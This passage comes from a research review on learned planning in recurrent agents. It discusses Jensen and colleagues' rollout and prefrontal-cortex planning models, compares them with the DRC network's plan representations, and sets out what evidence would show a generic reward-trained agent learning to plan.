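Other models from neuroscience plan more explicitly, partly because their designers built them to. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, trained a recurrent agent on small mazes whose walls and goal changed between episodes. Instead of moving, the agent could run a rollout, an imagined sequence of moves drawn from its own policy, and receive the result as a new input. Each rollout used some of the episode's limited time. The agent learned to run rollouts when they were useful, and it tended to run them in situations where people also took longer to think.

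Here the designers supplied the rollout procedure and trained the network to predict the effects of moves, which gave it a model. Through reward, the agent learned when to think and how to use the result. This setup is close to the thought actions that Hanna and Corrado analysed, and it provides little evidence on whether a network like the DRC would invent such a procedure by itself.

A later paper by Jensen and colleagues, *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (2025), describes a network with separate groups of units for each future moment. The researchers built in both its model and its planning procedure. The connections between groups encode the layout of the environment, so activity settles into a sequence of places that leads to reward. They also trained ordinary recurrent networks on the same kinds of task, and these learned a very similar solution. The solution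 resembles the DRC's extension kernels, except that it gives each place a time, whereas the DRC's maps mostly give each square a direction. The tasks called for planning and the researchers knew what solution to look for, so these networks are still some way from an agent that happens to learn planning in an open-ended world.

### A generic agent in a generic environment

Bush and colleagues write that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment "remains unanswered". None of the studies above settles the question, because each lacks a generic environment, training by reward alone, or clear evidence of a plan.

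The 2026 work on reward-trained agents hasn't changed this, because Rusch and colleagues, Anokhin and colleagues, and Du and Chung all looked for plans in agents that play Sokoban. To answer the question convincingly, researchers would need to study an ordinary recurrent network or transformer trained only on reward, in an environment without Sokoban's fixed grid of local moves, and show that editing the agent's plan changes what it does many steps later.
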